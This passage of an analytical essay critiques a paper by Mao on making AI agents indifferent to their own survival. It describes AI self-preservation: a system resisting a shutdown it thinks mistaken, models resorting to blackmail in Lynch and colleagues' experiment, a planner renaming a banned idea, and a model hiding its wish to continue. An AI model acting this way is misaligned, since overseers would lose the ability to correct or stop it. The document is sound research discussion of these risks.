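Mao accepts that an AI system may resist shutdown to protect its goal. In one of the paper's examples, a system that has spent five years preserving and expanding human knowledge would help hand over its work to a better successor, but it may resist a shutdown that would set back its goal. Elsewhere Mao claims that a system that doesn't value its own continuation would have no instrumental basis for blackmail or resistance, but the definition doesn't support this. In the main version of Lynch and colleagues' blackmail experiment, models could have acted to protect their assigned goal.

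To close this gap, the paper also proposes confining each reward to a single episode of work, so that nothing the system does now can earn it anything in later episodes, and rewarding the system for being easy to replace. This could discourage an agent from securing its position over months. It would help less in tests like Palisade's, where the shutdown interrupted a list of problems that was still worth finishing within the episode.

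The other measure is to ban the system from using "I continue to exist" in its plans. Mao recognises that a capable planner might get round the ban by renaming the idea, for example as "task continuity", and calls this an open problem. The ban also conflicts with the example of the knowledge-preserving system, which resists a mistaken shutdown because it judges that its own operation serves the goal. If the ban worked, the system couldn't make that judgement. A strict ban might even stop the coffee robot from leaving a note for its replacement, since the robot would have to consider that it might soon be off.

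Mao's experiments examine how models write about themselves. Six models, including three versions of Claude, each wrote 100 short self-descriptions. A program scored these for talk of the model's own future, self-protection, attachment to goals, and directness. None of the models came close to the indifferent profile under the program's more sophisticated scoring method.

In a further experiment, Mao trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on 500 passages in which an AI accepts its own impermanence. GPT-4o had adapted 150 of them from Montaigne's essays and written the rest. On a scale from 0 (like writing that expresses acceptance of an end) to 1 (like writing that expresses a desire to continue), the model's score for talk of the future fell from 0.73 to 0.57, and its score for attachment to goals from 0.95 to 0.71.

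Mao also trained a second copy on 500 passages about wanting to persist and grow. Its score for talk of the future barely moved, which suggests that the content of the first set caused the change in the first copy's score. But the second copy's score for attachment to goals fell as well, to 0.82, although its training text was full of goals. Mao attributes this to the scoring method, which picks up talk of purpose in general. The scale is also weak because the texts that defined its accepting end included passages by Montaigne and passages that GPT-4o had written in answer to the same prompt as most of the training text. To a large extent, then, the experiment shows that a model trained on one kind of writing will produce more of it.

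In another of Mao's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 described its life a year ahead and often said that a newer model would have replaced it. Mao then told it that it would end completely in a year, with no successor, and asked what it hoped to do in the remaining time. Its score for talk of its own future, based on word counts, fell from 0.33 to 0.08, and many answers said that the ending didn't trouble it. Mao considers this the behaviour to expect from an indifferent model. But a model told that it will end in a year has less future to talk about, and Mao acknowledges that Claude may have learned to speak this way from what Anthropic has published about retiring its models.

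None of these models had an opportunity to resist anything, so it is a conjecture that training on such text would reduce shutdown resistance, and Mao says that the paper does not test it. A system might also learn to sound calm about its end while still preferring to continue. Mao calls this condition "suppressed teleological frustration" and accepts that the system's written answers alone could not reveal it.

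### Survival, care and the off switch

Defenders of vulnerable machines can reply that a being with something to lose doesn't always put itself first. Parents, for example, run into burning houses to save their children. If the care robot cares enough about the residents, it will accept being switched off when it believes it might drop someone because its joints are worn. But its concern for them helps only when it agrees with the person switching it off. Suppose the manager tries to switch the robot off because it is lifting people too roughly, but the robot is convinced that nobody else can look after them properly. It then has reason to resist both to survive and to protect what it believes is the residents' welfare.

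The best argument for making agents indifferent to their own survival is more modest than Mao's. An indifferent agent can still have reasons to preserve itself, but they all depend on its task, and engineers have some control over them. They can give the agent short tasks, arrange a good replacement, or train it to count an ordered stop as success. None of these measures would remove a separate motive to keep running, which is a reason not to add one on purpose, whatever one thinks about mattering. The argument is less reassuring about an agent with an open-ended goal, or a model that has already picked up a survival motive from its training text.

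An agent can be indifferent to its own survival and still give great weight to other people. An engineer could aim for a robot with a high $k$ for the residents and no weight on itself. An enactivist would say that this robot doesn't really care about anyone, because it has nothing at stake from which care could develop. But the combination is coherent as a description of behaviour, and most people would want it in a machine that lifts an elderly relative.

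Christov-Moore and colleagues could still argue that only a machine with needs of its own will recognise a person's needs when they take an unfamiliar form. Researchers could test this in simulation by training two groups of agents with the same reward for helping, and giving one group bodies that wear out and that the agents have to maintain. They could then confront both groups with kinds of distress absent from training, and with an operator who wants to switch them off. If the vulnerable agents noticed more of the distress and resisted the operator no more often, the case for giving machines something to lose would be much stronger. If they were better at helping but harder to switch off, designers would have to decide how much extra resistance to accept in exchange for better help.
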